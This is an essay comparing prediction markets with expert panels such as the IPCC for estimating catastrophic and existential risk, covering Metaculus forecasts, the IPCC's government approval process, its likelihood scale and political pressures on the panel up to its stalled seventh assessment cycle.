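# Prediction Markets or Expert Panels for Estimating Catastrophic Risks

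## What would a trusted estimate of catastrophic risk require?

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or ruins a large share of humanity, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, extreme climate change or a loss of human control over artificial intelligence (AI). Forecasters usually define a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's people within five years. Existential risk is the narrower chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses its long-term prospects. Governments need to know roughly how probable such events are to decide how much to spend on preventing them, and voters need to know this to judge the spending. Neither currently has a source of estimates that most people trust.

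A trusted estimate might come from an assessment panel or a prediction market. An assessment panel is a standing body of appointed experts that reviews published research and reports an agreed judgement to governments. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. For example, a price of $0.20 for a contract that pays $1 if a Category 5 hurricane hits Florida this year implies a probability of 20%.

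### Figures that do not agree

In *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, the blogger Michael Dickens (July 2025) wrote that he more or less adopts Metaculus's combined forecast on most questions about the future, but could not do so for human extinction. Metaculus is a website where users make forecasts for points rather than money. One of its questions gave a 0.3% chance of extinction before 2100. The "community prediction", which combines users' forecasts, implied a 12.16% chance across a linked series of questions that the population would fall by more than 95% in the same period. Metaculus's other method, which gives more weight to users with good records, implied a 3.66% chance of such a fall.

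No user forecast the implied figures directly. Tamay had earlier explained how to derive them in the Metaculus essay *A Global Catastrophe This Century*. The method multiplies the chance of any catastrophe by the chance that a particular cause, such as nuclear war, is responsible, and by the chance that a catastrophe of that type goes on to destroy at least 95% of the population. It then adds the results for all causes. With the chance of a catastrophe then at 18%, the sum was 3.67%. Adding the results assumes that only one of the causes can strike. If the causes are independent instead, the total is 3.64%, so the choice of assumption matters little and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the forecasts.

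The conflict has since shrunk. Within two weeks, a reader replied to Dickens with newer community figures of 0.5% for extinction and 3.5% for a 95% loss of population (a 35% chance of a catastrophe times a 10% chance that it becomes that severe). The reader also pointed out that these are different events. The two figures are consistent if humanity would have about a one in seven chance of dying out after losing 95% of its population. By autumn 2025, the main question, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, stood at 1%, with a 35% chance of a 10% fall in population. Metaculus users also gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million, about 5% of its present size. Multiplying the 35% chance of a catastrophe by July's 10% chance that it becomes that severe and this 22% chance of extinction gives about 0.8%, close to users' direct estimate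 of 1%.

So part of Dickens's complaint compares unlike things, but the rest is sound. Two methods of averaging forecasts on the same questions gave 12.16% and 3.66%, and readers have no obvious way to choose between them. It is also hard to base policy on a figure that can triple in a few months, from 0.3% to 1%, without any catastrophe occurring.

Other sources do no better. Dickens notes that in a forecasting tournament on extinction, the final estimates of specialists and superforecasters (people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts) differed by about a factor of ten. He also cites a 2023 survey of AI experts. Their median answer was 5% when asked whether AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, and 10% when asked whether AI would do so because people had failed to control it. An outcome cannot be more probable from one particular cause than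 from any cause. The widest disagreement appears in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood...* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), which reviews 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. Two of them estimate the risk that influenza research sets off a pandemic. Both use the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that containment then fails, but they differ by a factor of more than ten million.

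One response is to give up on numbers altogether. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that an insurer can price a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but extinction through AI has no comparable set of past cases, so the estimates are too weak to guide policy. This objection is strong for AI but weaker for asteroid strikes and volcanic eruptions, where geology offers at least a disputed record of past events. Beard and colleagues, though sceptical of existing figures, still think that somebody has to quantify the risks, because governments must rank dangers and sometimes accept more of one to reduce another. A minister who funds pandemic preparedness ahead of asteroid defence without naming a probability has still compared the two, but hasn't shown how. The objection to numbers applies equally to expert panels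 and prediction markets, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

### The case for a market

The economist Robin Hanson argued for markets in *Could Gambling Save Science?* (1990), saying that universities reward researchers for telling a good story and pleasing colleagues, and only weakly for being right. He thought the problem was worst when a scientific question starts to matter for policy, as with the "Star Wars" missile shield and the greenhouse effect. Journalists then seek out the scientists most given to exaggeration, advocates on each side accuse the other of bias, and "any honest consensus of relevant experts is usually lost from public view."

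Hanson's remedy was a betting market on each disputed question. Newspapers would print the odds, the public would treat them as the current academic consensus, and a researcher who made a strong claim would have to back it with at least a token bet. His example was Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 but was not taken seriously by geologists until the 1960s. In a market, Wegener could have offered small bets at odds of one to four, in effect giving his theory at least a 20% chance. Geologists who called the theory impossible would have had to bet against it to move the odds, since ridicule would have had no effect on them. If they had let the odds stand, they would have been admitting that the theory deserved study. Hanson also wanted markets to pay for research. He imagined a laboratory that spends about $300,000 on measuring the mass of a subatomic particle,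 trades on the result before announcing it, and makes $400,000.

Both stories are thought experiments, so they show what the incentives would be, but not whether people would respond to them. In the Wegener case, Hanson suggested that an official body of geologists might judge the question a century later. A market can therefore still rely on a panel of experts for settlement, the decision on whether the event happened and who is paid, although Hanson expected most traders to have sold their bets long before then.

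Scott Alexander makes the modern version of the argument on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He claims that prediction markets are "accurate and canonical" in ideal conditions. He uses "accurate" to mean that they do at least as well as any other source over the long run. If a well-known election forecaster were consistently better than the market, traders could profit by copying the forecaster's figures, and their trades would move the price towards those figures until the advantage was gone. He uses "canonical" to mean that there is one shared number, which ends the argument over which expert to believe. If one epidemiologist puts the chance of a virus reaching the country at 70%, another says 90% and a conspiracy theorist says zero, an outsider can use the market price instead of choosing among them. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can bet against it, and makes money if they are right.

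Alexander sees prediction markets as a way out of a wider collapse of trust. Official bodies can fall into the wrong hands, and he gives the US Environmental Protection Agency under Donald Trump as an example. He argues that people can accept a market price without trusting an authority. Those on opposite sides of politics have the same reason to accept it, since either the price is about right or they can get rich by correcting it.

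Alexander acknowledges that his argument depends on certain conditions. Traders will not bother to correct a 4% error in a one-year contract if shares return 5%, and they will stay away if they suspect that the operator might fail or settle the question wrongly. For questions about 2100, when most of today's bettors will be dead, he thinks forecasting tournaments work better than markets. Dickens was asking questions of this kind. The argument also has a gap that would remain even in a perfect market. Alexander shows why a reasonable person should defer to the price, and he expects repeated losses to persuade doubters. But people who think the exchange is rigged, or who object to gambling, can ignore the price without losing anything, because they don't bet.

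### The case for a panel

Supporters of panels, by contrast, start with the people who have to act. The IPCC belongs to its member governments, which commission its reports and give final approval, as a researcher who has studied the panel for 15 years explained for Aberystwyth University (2024). When governments accept the long chapters of a report, they acknowledge that the text gives "a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject matter", according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024). Delegates review the short summary more strictly, approving each line. De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, calls the effect of this procedure ownership, meaning that member states take an active part in the assessment and come to regard the content as partly theirs. This is expected to make the reports more legitimate and more relevant to policy.

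The strongest argument for an intergovernmental panel is that governments act on findings they helped commission and accept. A minister can dismiss an estimate from a website or a foreign university, but would find it more awkward to dismiss a finding that the minister's own delegation signed in front of the other member states. Nobody has made such a commitment to a market price, however accurate it is.

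The practical value of government ownership is uncertain, since accepting a report does not oblige any government to act on it. Ownership also limits what a report can say, because governments can only own what they can all agree to.

### Four tests

The arguments for prediction markets and for expert panels barely overlap. Hanson and Alexander are mainly concerned with making the estimate accurate and keeping advocates away from it, while the defence of panels is about who will listen. Comparing them requires a common set of tests, and the most widely used comes from research on environmental advice. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) studied water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. They concluded that information influences decisions only if its audience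 finds it salient, credible and legitimate at the same time.

Salience, or usefulness for decisions, is relevance to a choice that somebody faces. A farmer, for example, needs to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall. Credibility is how far an audience believes a body's statements are accurate. Legitimacy is how far the audience accepts that the body was set up and run fairly and gave the people affected a proper hearing. All three are perceptions and vary with the audience. The US Congress and farmers in Zimbabwe may judge the same report differently.

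Accuracy has to be a separate test for exactly that reason. A body can be widely believed and wrong, or right and ignored.

Cash and colleagues give two examples of scientific assessment that did well in one respect and badly in another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment was a large scientific review for the governments that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity. It answered questions that interested those governments little, and they largely ignored it. The early IPCC took great care to be credible, using peer review and vetting participants, but developing countries still complained that their scientists and perspectives were missing. *When "Good Evidence" Is Not Enough*, a study of malaria policy at the World Health Organization, found a similar pattern inside expert committees. Technically sound evidence was not enough to secure general agreement, because committee members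 also wanted it to fit the policy question and cared whether the process had been fair.

Improving a body on one test can make it worse on another. Involving officials helps experts answer the right questions, but outsiders may then suspect that politics has shaped the answers. Excluding officials protects credibility but makes the estimates less useful, and excluding sceptics or unorthodox experts for the same purpose makes the process look unfair. A panel that gives every region a seat may gain legitimacy but lose some forecasting skill. An open market may forecast well and still seem unfair, because rich traders can place larger bets than poor ones. Alexander answers that other traders will profit by correcting any bias that wealth introduces, but this addresses the market's accuracy rather than its fairness.

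None of the cases behind this framework involved a global catastrophe, and *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World of Knowledge and Action* (Cash and Belloy, 2020) calls its own argument for the framework's usefulness in a "post-truth world" tentative. Most people cannot check expert claims, so they judge them by who took part, which organisation was in charge, and whether its earlier predictions came true. People trust a weather service because they find out every day whether it was right. But if a panel puts the chance of a catastrophe this decade at 1% and none happens, almost nobody has learned anything about the panel. Forecasters have records on questions that settle within months or a few years, but Tamay concedes there is little evidence that this skill extends to forecasts decades ahead. People therefore have to judge by reputation and procedure, which are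 also what a political opponent can most easily attack.

It is also hard to make an estimate useful. If people believe it, they may act to reduce the danger, which then makes the estimate wrong. Beard and colleagues deal with this by assuming that efforts to reduce each risk continue at roughly their current level. Besides that single figure, a government would need to know how much a particular policy would lower the probability.

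### Three kinds of politicisation

Critics of panels and critics of markets both warn of politicisation, but the word covers several things that do different damage.

Pressure on content changes what a body reports. In 2014 governments heavily cut the section on international cooperation in an IPCC summary on limiting climate change. *Understanding the IPCC*, an article in the magazine Resources by one of the report's authors, explains that the delegates never added text and only deleted passages they could not agree on. The full chapter on the subject, 79 pages excluding references, was unchanged, but people who read only the summary got a less complete account than the scientists had written. The equivalent in a market would be a trader who buys to shift the published price, or a government that pressures whoever decides the settlement.

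Pressure over procedure and money comes earlier, and affects who takes part, the timetable and whether the body can pay for its work. Governments were already divided at the start of the IPCC's current cycle, long before there was final wording to dispute. The Aberystwyth University article attributes that division to the panel's success, because the better it becomes at spreading climate knowledge, the more deeply it is drawn into climate politics. Markets also depend on permission from the state. US regulators allowed the exchange PredictIt to operate on condition that nobody bet more than $850 on its site. Alexander estimates that correcting the site's slight conservative lean would have taken about $85,000, so the limit allowed the lean to persist, whether or not regulators intended that.

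Attacks on reputation target the audience's belief in an estimate and the procedure behind it, but don't change either. Hanson described this in 1990 when he complained of advocates who met every finding with a charge of bias or self-interest. Such a campaign can reduce the share of the public willing to act on a panel's figures or a market's price without making them less accurate.

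## How does the IPCC reach its conclusions?

The IPCC does no research itself. Its three working groups review the published literature. One covers the physical science, another covers the effects of climate change and how societies can adapt, and the third covers ways to limit climate change, known as mitigation. The process is unusually well documented for the mitigation report that governments approved in Berlin in April 2014, because several of its authors complained in public about the final week.

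### From outline to final draft

The report took six years. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), governments agreed in April 2008 to prepare a fifth assessment, experts met in Venice in July 2009 to outline the chapters, and governments approved the outlines in Bali that October. The Bulletin's reporters attend UN environmental talks, including many of the IPCC's.

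In this first stage, called scoping, governments decide a report's outline, timetable and budget. Some have used it to keep subjects out of reports. De Pryck notes that governments have at times opposed even the term "fossil fuel" in an outline, though authors keep considerable freedom in how they treat each topic. The current cycle is held up because governments have not agreed on its timetable. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that they put off the decision again in December 2026, when they agreed on a budget for 2027.

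Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), the working group's bureau, a small committee of climate experts elected by the member governments, chooses among them and can also pick people whom nobody nominated. The bureau has to aim for a range of scientific views and a mix of regions, normally with at least two authors from developing countries. The 2014 mitigation report had 235 authors from 58 countries (Knopf, 2014).

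The authors send a first draft to outside experts, who normally have eight weeks to comment. A second draft goes to both experts and governments, and each government returns a single combined set of comments. Each chapter has two to four review editors who did not help write it. According to a guide by the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), their job includes making sure that "genuine controversies are reflected adequately" in the text. Authors must respond to every comment but need not accept any. The mitigation report drew more than 38,000 comments. Once a report is finished, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' responses.

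The working group's co-chairs draft the Summary for Policymakers alongside the chapters, and governments comment on it in writing once more before they meet. De Pryck describes how authors use these comments to work out which sentences some government will never accept. The authors may then soften such a sentence before the meeting or decide to defend it there. Counting the cuts made in the meeting therefore misses some of the governments' influence.

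### Who can change what

Governments accept the chapters only as a whole, and the lead authors remain responsible for the content. The summary can lead to changes in a chapter only if its approved wording departs from the chapter's. The authors may then change the chapter to match, and they must list the changes in writing. The IPCC's official record of the Berlin meeting notes some of these changes, including one concerning the glossary's definitions of terms such as "carbon price".

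In the line-by-line review of the summary, delegates propose changes to a sentence, and the authors say whether the evidence supports them. If a few delegations remain unhappy, they meet the authors in a corner of the hall. If many do, the chair sets up a contact group, a separate meeting run by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. A sentence passes once nobody objects. If objections persist, the meeting can record the dissent in a footnote or in its minutes, or delete the sentence.

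Authors can usually refuse a change they consider wrong. The written rules call only for consulting them on whether the summary matches the report, but De Pryck explains that changing a statement without their consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. Authors have no similar power to keep a sentence in, because the meeting works by consensus and one determined delegation can hold up a passage until the others agree to drop it. The summary is therefore unlikely to contain false statements but may well omit true ones.

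As a last resort, authors can resign. The philosopher John Broome, who helped write the 2014 Synthesis Report, which combined the findings of the three working groups, recalled that delegates came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, and the two sides reached agreement the next day. Authors can occasionally save a paragraph this way, but they can hardly threaten to resign over every disputed line.

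### The cuts in Berlin

Representatives of 107 governments attended the Berlin session. Many of the arguments ended in compromises that did little harm. For example, the draft said that burning fossil fuels had caused 80% of the growth in greenhouse gas emissions from 2000 to 2010. Saudi Arabia, supported by several other countries, wanted a longer period and no mention of fossil fuels. The IPCC's chair warned that suppressing facts would be a "dereliction of the IPCC's responsibility". The final sentence kept the finding, attributing about 78% of the growth since 1970, and a similar share from 2000 to 2010, to fossil fuels and industrial processes.

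The figures that grouped countries by income were cut from the summary. IPCC authors had used the World Bank's four income groups to show where emissions were growing. They said income predicted a country's emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed. The results were awkward for large emerging economies. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary* (Pidcock, 2014) reports that emissions from industrialised countries had begun to level off, while those from upper-middle-income countries had risen fast. A new climate treaty was due the following year, and the figures could have affected how countries shared out emissions cuts.

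A contact group argued about this for three days. The authors offered a version that used the word "income" only in a footnote on method, but some countries rejected that too. On the Friday evening, co-chair Ottmar Edenhofer told the full meeting that there was no consensus. Delegates then deleted three figures based on income groups and one based on regions, along with the related text. One country suggested telling readers which chapters contained the deleted material, but China, India, Saudi Arabia and others objected, and the meeting removed those references as well.

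The objecting governments did have a scientific argument. Critics quoted by Third World Resurgence said that assigning a country permanently to one group could distort the results. If analysts sort countries by their income at the end of a period, a country that grew rapidly is counted in a higher group for the whole period. Its growing emissions then make that group's emissions seem to have risen faster than those of countries that were at that income level all along. According to Inter Press Service's *IPCC Climate Report Calls for "Major Institutional Change"* (2014), Saudi Arabia set out its objections in a formal note of "substantial reservation", which nine other countries reportedly signed. But a flaw of this kind is a reason to add a caveat or improve the chart, not to avoid telling readers where to find the original. Opponents of the figures also said openly that the issue was political.

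The section on international cooperation went through a faster version of the same process. Stavins (2014), who was mainly responsible for the text, described it in an open letter to the co-chairs, *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* The meeting reached the section at about 10 p.m. on the last Friday. A contact group had two hours to agree on wording, and did so by deleting almost 75% of the text. Several of the delegates in the room introduced themselves as negotiators in the UN climate talks, so they were judging a review of research on their own work. Stavins called this an "irreconcilable conflict of interest". He did not blame the delegates, who he thought were doing their jobs, and he stressed that his complaint covered only this section.

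Stavins was defending his own draft, but the co-chairs did not dispute his account of the cuts. In the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014), they replied that the authors had also agreed to the final text, so it remained scientifically credible. The authors' agreement is a fair defence of the sentences that were left, but it does little to justify the omissions, because their alternative at one in the morning may have been no section at all.

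Delegates also made a smaller cut that matters more for catastrophic risk. A paragraph on how far temperatures would rise without further action to reduce emissions included the warning that "higher temperatures cannot be excluded due to climate response uncertainties". The meeting agreed to delete it at China's suggestion. The published summary still gave a range of 2.5°C to 7.8°C for warming by 2100, but without the warning that temperatures could exceed it.

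### The comments leaked in 2021

In October 2021, shortly before a UN climate conference in Glasgow, Greenpeace's investigative unit, Unearthed, received a large leaked set of government comments on a draft of the IPCC's next mitigation report. Rowlatt and Gerken (2021) reported in the BBC's *COP26* that Saudi Arabia, Japan and Australia were among the countries asking for the report to play down the need to move rapidly away from fossil fuels. Brazil and Argentina, both large beef producers, wanted passages on the climate benefits of eating less meat removed, according to DW's *Leaks show attempts to water down UN climate report*. The Australian government called the claims of interference "categorically false" (SBS, *Australia rejects leaked claims it lobbied to change major UN climate report*).

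The leaked documents came from an earlier stage than the Berlin cuts, one at which governments have much less power. They were review comments, and Greenpeace's *Fossil fuel producing countries pushing back against climate action* itself pointed out that authors check each comment against the scientific literature and have no obligation to accept it. The leak is good evidence of what some governments wanted, but it doesn't show that they got it. IPCC rules would have made the comments public anyway once the report was finished.

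Review comments don't reliably predict what will happen at approval. David Victor, a political scientist who helped write the 2014 report, said that almost none of its 38,000 review comments gave any hint of the fight over country groups (Howard, 2014, *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies*). A government that loses an argument in review can raise it again in the plenary, where it has an effective veto. It can also save its objection for the last week.

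### The defence of approval

In July 2014 the journal *Science* published three articles by researchers who had helped write the mitigation report. They disagreed about what the Berlin meeting had shown. Victor and two colleagues argued that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had agreed on after years of review. Victor told Howard that he would ideally like a firmer separation between scientists and diplomats, but couldn't imagine governments agreeing to it.

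Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha disagreed. According to SEI's *Political implications of data presentation*, they argued that government ownership sets the IPCC apart from "any number of technical reports", and that shielding the summary from governments would make it less relevant to policy. They wanted scientists and officials to talk more, and earlier. Victor doubted that earlier talks would have prevented the dispute in Berlin.

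Edenhofer, writing with Jan Minx, took a position between them. He rejected the charge that the document had become a summary *by* policymakers, according to *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), a statement from PIK, his research institute in Potsdam. But he warned that the IPCC would lose relevance unless it found a way to include assessments of climate policies in the summaries that governments approve.

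Even Stavins saw merit in the procedure. A week after publishing his letter, he wrote in Resources that approval forces governments to pay attention, and that it was "hardly trivial" that they had all agreed that humans are causing climate change and that it poses significant threats. The veto makes such statements more persuasive. When Saudi Arabia, a major oil exporter, accepts a sentence about the harm done by fossil fuels, an outsider has good reason to think the evidence is strong. But an outsider can conclude very little from the absence of a sentence, because a government may have blocked it.

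However, the commitment is looser than its defenders suggest. De Pryck gives the example of the IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming. The United States approved the summary along with other governments, then had the minutes record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the UN climate conference later that year, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a motion to "welcome" the report.

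The other part of the defence is that the cuts left the chapters and the authors' Technical Summary intact. This preserves the scientific record but does less for public understanding, since the chapters ran to about 2,000 pages and the Summary for Policymakers to 33. Charles Kolstad, another of the report's authors, told Howard that people saw the shorter summary as the main product and thought it looked like a censored version of what the authors had written. He still thought it would be a mistake to move policymakers away from the process.

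### Putting numbers on words

Authors also have to say how sure they are of their findings. They can express confidence on a scale from "very low" to "very high", based on the strength of the evidence and how much experts agree. When they can estimate a probability, they use standard IPCC terms that each stand for a fixed range of probabilities.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
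| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

IPCC reports sometimes add intermediate terms, such as "extremely likely" for 95–100%. The ranges overlap, so an event with a 99.5% chance is both "likely" and "virtually certain".

The scale is meant to make "likely" mean the same thing in every chapter. In experiments with Americans, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found that people read "very likely" as less probable than the IPCC intended and "very unlikely" as more probable. Interpretations also varied with people's politics and their views on climate change.

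The team then repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages and found the same pattern. Of about 10,000 people, only 27% interpreted the terms as the IPCC does, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. Printing the numerical range beside each term took little effort and raised the share to 40%, but most readers still misunderstood the terms. Translation adds to the problem. *Lost in translation?*, a comparison of British and Chinese readers, found that the Chinese interpretations were much further from the official meanings and varied more.

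The scale is partly responsible for the misreading, because the official range for "likely" includes 99%, and few people would use that word for something they thought 99% certain. Budescu (2016) recommended that the IPCC always print numbers next to the words and let authors narrow the range when the evidence allows, for example by writing "likely (65%–75%)". IPCC authors disagreed about whether the findings called for any change. One of them, N. H. Ravindranath, told Verma, Howgego and Padma (2014) that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing terms and raised no serious objection, although any who had misread a term without realising it would have had no reason to object.

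For catastrophes, the larger problem is the bottom of the scale. A risk of 1 in 100 and a risk of 1 in a million are both "exceptionally unlikely", although one is 10,000 times the other. If an event would kill 10% of the world's 8 billion people, the expected loss (the number of deaths multiplied by the probability) is 8 million lives at 1 in 100 and 800 at 1 in a million. A government might reasonably spend very different sums on the two risks. The rise in the Metaculus forecast of human extinction from 0.3% to 1% would not have changed the IPCC's term either. The IPCC's guidance allows authors to give a probability or a numerical range instead of a term when they have enough evidence. A panel on catastrophic risk would have to do so routinely, and to distinguish between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, often with little evidence.

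### Projections are not predictions

Most of the IPCC's probabilities about the future are also conditional. The 2014 summary rates scenarios in which greenhouse gases reach a concentration of about 450 parts per million in 2100 as "likely" to keep warming below 2°C, meaning that the chance is at least 66% if the world follows such a path. That figure doesn't indicate whether the world will follow it. This kind of statement is called a projection, whereas a prediction would give the chance of staying below 2°C after taking into account everything that governments and companies might do.

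To turn projections into a prediction, a forecaster needs a probability for each scenario. The overall chance of an outcome is then

P(outcome) = P(scenario 1) × P(outcome if scenario 1) + P(scenario 2) × P(outcome if scenario 2) + …

for a set of scenarios that covers every possibility without overlapping. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous level of warming has a 10% chance if countries cut emissions sharply and a 60% chance if they don't. Someone who thinks sharp cuts are 80% likely should put the overall risk at 20%. Someone who thinks they are only 20% likely should put it at 50%. The two agree entirely on the climate science.

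The 2014 report did not supply those weights. It drew on about 300 scenarios without new climate policies and 900 with them, but the 75% share with new policies reflects which scenarios researchers chose to model, not the probability that such policies would be adopted. Edenhofer compared scientists to mapmakers, who show where each route leads, and policymakers to navigators, who choose one. This division of labour suits a body that answers to governments, which approve its summary line by line. If the summary forecast emissions, the IPCC would have to ask governments to approve an estimate of how likely they are to break their own promises.

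Ministers often need projections. In the invented example, sharp cuts reduce the risk from 60% to 10%, and that difference helps show how much the cuts are worth. But a projection can't provide a single figure for how probable a catastrophe is, and this limitation is greater for some dangers than for others. Researchers can model how many people would starve after a nuclear war of a given size, but an assessment that stopped there would leave out the probability of the war.

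## Has political pressure eroded the IPCC's credibility?

The IPCC has faced political pressure since its second assessment report in 1995. Some of it targeted the content of reports, as with the cuts to the 2014 summary, but more targeted the panel's leadership, timetable, funding or reputation. The current dispute is over procedure and is unprecedented for the panel. Governments have argued for nearly three years about when the next reports should appear, and the United States has withdrawn. Surveys nevertheless show no general collapse of trust in climate scientists. A wide partisan gap in trust has opened in the United States, but it began before the panel's best-known scandals.

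### Chapter 8 and a new chair

The first serious accusation concerned chapter 8 of the 1995 report, on whether scientists could yet detect a human influence on the climate. Its lead author was Benjamin Santer of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. When governments met in Madrid that November to approve the summary, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait contested the chapter's findings. This pressure on the report's content largely failed, and the summary said that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate."

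After the meeting, Santer revised the chapter to address review comments and make it consistent with the summary. He removed several sentences that stressed doubt, including one that said no study had shown clear evidence tying the observed changes to greenhouse gases. The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group for fossil fuel producers, carmakers and other industries, called this "scientific cleansing". In June 1996 Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former head of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that he had "never witnessed a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process".

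Seitz attacked the panel's reputation by alleging political influence on its content. His side could point to one document that was awkward for the IPCC, a US State Department request before the Madrid meeting to keep the chapters open until afterward and have authors adjust them then. Santer replied, with about 40 colleagues, that he had made the changes himself on scientific grounds and that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length. The historian Paul Edwards and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider, himself an IPCC author, later examined the case and found no breach of the rules, but the rules barely covered what authors could change once governments had accepted a chapter. The panel was at fault for leaving this open, and in 1999 it rewrote its procedures and added the review editors who now check how authors handle comments.

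The next episode was about who led the panel. Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist at the World Bank, had chaired the IPCC since 1997 and spoke bluntly about the need to cut emissions. In February 2001, weeks after George W. Bush became president, a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil asked the White House in a memo, "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?" The Bush administration declined to support Watson for a second term and backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist. Pachauri won the election in April 2002 by 76 votes to 49.

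This pressure was over a matter of procedure, the choice of chair, and a government got the result it wanted. The memo doesn't prove that ExxonMobil decided the matter, because many developing countries also wanted a chair from the developing world after two from rich countries. If the aim was to soften the reports, it failed. The 2001 report said greenhouse gases had "likely" caused most of the recent warming, and the 2007 report, produced under Pachauri, raised that to "very likely".

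### Stolen emails and melting glaciers

In November 2009, about three weeks before a UN climate conference in Copenhagen, someone published more than 1,000 emails stolen from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. Several of the unit's scientists had written parts of IPCC reports. In one email, the unit's director, Phil Jones, wrote of a "trick" to "hide the decline". He was describing a graph that joined thermometer readings to temperatures estimated from tree rings, which stop matching the thermometers after about 1960. In another email, he said he would keep two papers he thought poor out of the next IPCC report, even if that meant redefining peer review.

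The second email was more serious for the IPCC because it suggested that an author might use his position to exclude critics. The journal *Nature* pointed out that the 2007 report had cited and discussed both papers. In July 2010, an independent review led by Muir Russell, a former civil servant, found that the scientists' rigour and honesty were not in doubt and that nothing in the emails undermined the IPCC's conclusions. It also criticised the scientists for a pattern of secrecy about their data and called one version of the temperature graph misleading.

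The affair was an attack on reputation, and it made the panel's own mistake more damaging. The 2007 report on the effects of climate change had said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if they kept melting at the current rate. Glaciers hundreds of metres thick cannot melt that fast. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article based on a scientist's remarks. Reviewers had questioned the passage before publication, but the claim stayed in. When an Indian government paper challenged alarming accounts of the glaciers in late 2009, Pachauri dismissed it as "voodoo science". In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that it had not applied its own standards of evidence.

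The false date appeared in one paragraph of a volume of nearly 1,000 pages and was not in the Summary for Policymakers. It still damaged the panel's credibility, because the panel had attached its calibrated term "very likely" to hearsay. No government had pressed for the claim, so the error came from poor checking rather than politicisation. It also shows a weakness in relying on government approval to catch errors, since delegates argue over the politically important sentences in the summary and almost nobody outside the author team has a reason to check the rest as closely.

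The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council to review the panel's procedures. The council represented national science academies and has since become part of the InterAcademy Partnership. Its committee, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, reported in August 2010 that the assessment process had been a success overall but needed fundamental reform. It found that:

- review editors had too little power to make authors deal with criticism;
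- the report on the effects of climate change had expressed high confidence in some statements that were vague or had little evidence behind them;
- the panel had no policy on conflicts of interest;
- it had responded slowly and badly when people found errors.

Over the next two years the IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, a procedure for correcting errors and common guidance on expressing uncertainty. It also set up an executive committee to act between plenary sessions and limited future chairs to one term. It did not appoint the full-time executive director that the council had recommended. These reforms dealt mainly with the quality and conduct of assessments and did not change the consensus rule, which has since brought the panel close to a shutdown.

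### Six meetings without a timetable

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments review their collective progress on climate change every five years in a "global stocktake" and use the result to guide their next national targets. The first stocktake ended in Dubai in 2023, and the second will end in November 2028 at COP33, a UN climate conference. The IPCC's seventh assessment cycle began in July 2023, and the dispute is over whether all three of its main reports should come out before that conference.

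Governments have failed to agree on a full timetable at six meetings in a row: Istanbul and Sofia in 2024, Hangzhou and Lima in 2025, and Bangkok and Addis Ababa in 2026. In Istanbul they did set a 2029 date for the synthesis report, which will combine the other three reports. In earlier cycles they always agreed on the full timetable within two years. The dates below come from Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the standoff, published before the Addis Ababa meeting. The last column shows the time from the start of the cycle to the mitigation report.

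| Cycle | Began | Timetable agreed | Mitigation report | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nov 1988 | Jun 1989 | Jun 1990 | 1 year 7 months |
| Second | Feb 1992 | Jun 1993 | Oct 1995 | 3 years 8 months |
| Third | Sep 1997 | Oct 1998 | Mar 2001 | 3 years 6 months |
| Fourth | Apr 2002 | Nov 2003 | May 2007 | 5 years 1 month |
| Fifth | Apr 2008 | Oct 2009 | Apr 2014 | 6 years |
| Sixth | Oct 2015 | Sep 2017 | Apr 2022 | 6 years 6 months |
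| Seventh | Jul 2023 | Not yet | Sep 2028 to Jul 2029 (proposed) | 5 years 2 months to 6 years |

The meetings have become less fair as they have become more difficult. The Hangzhou session overran by more than 30 hours, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China*. Many delegations from small islands and the poorest countries could not stay, so the others made the final decisions without them. Governments did agree there on the outlines of the three reports, which allowed the IPCC to recruit authors. In Lima the co-chairs offered a compromise with longer review periods and later approval sessions, but governments could not agree on it.

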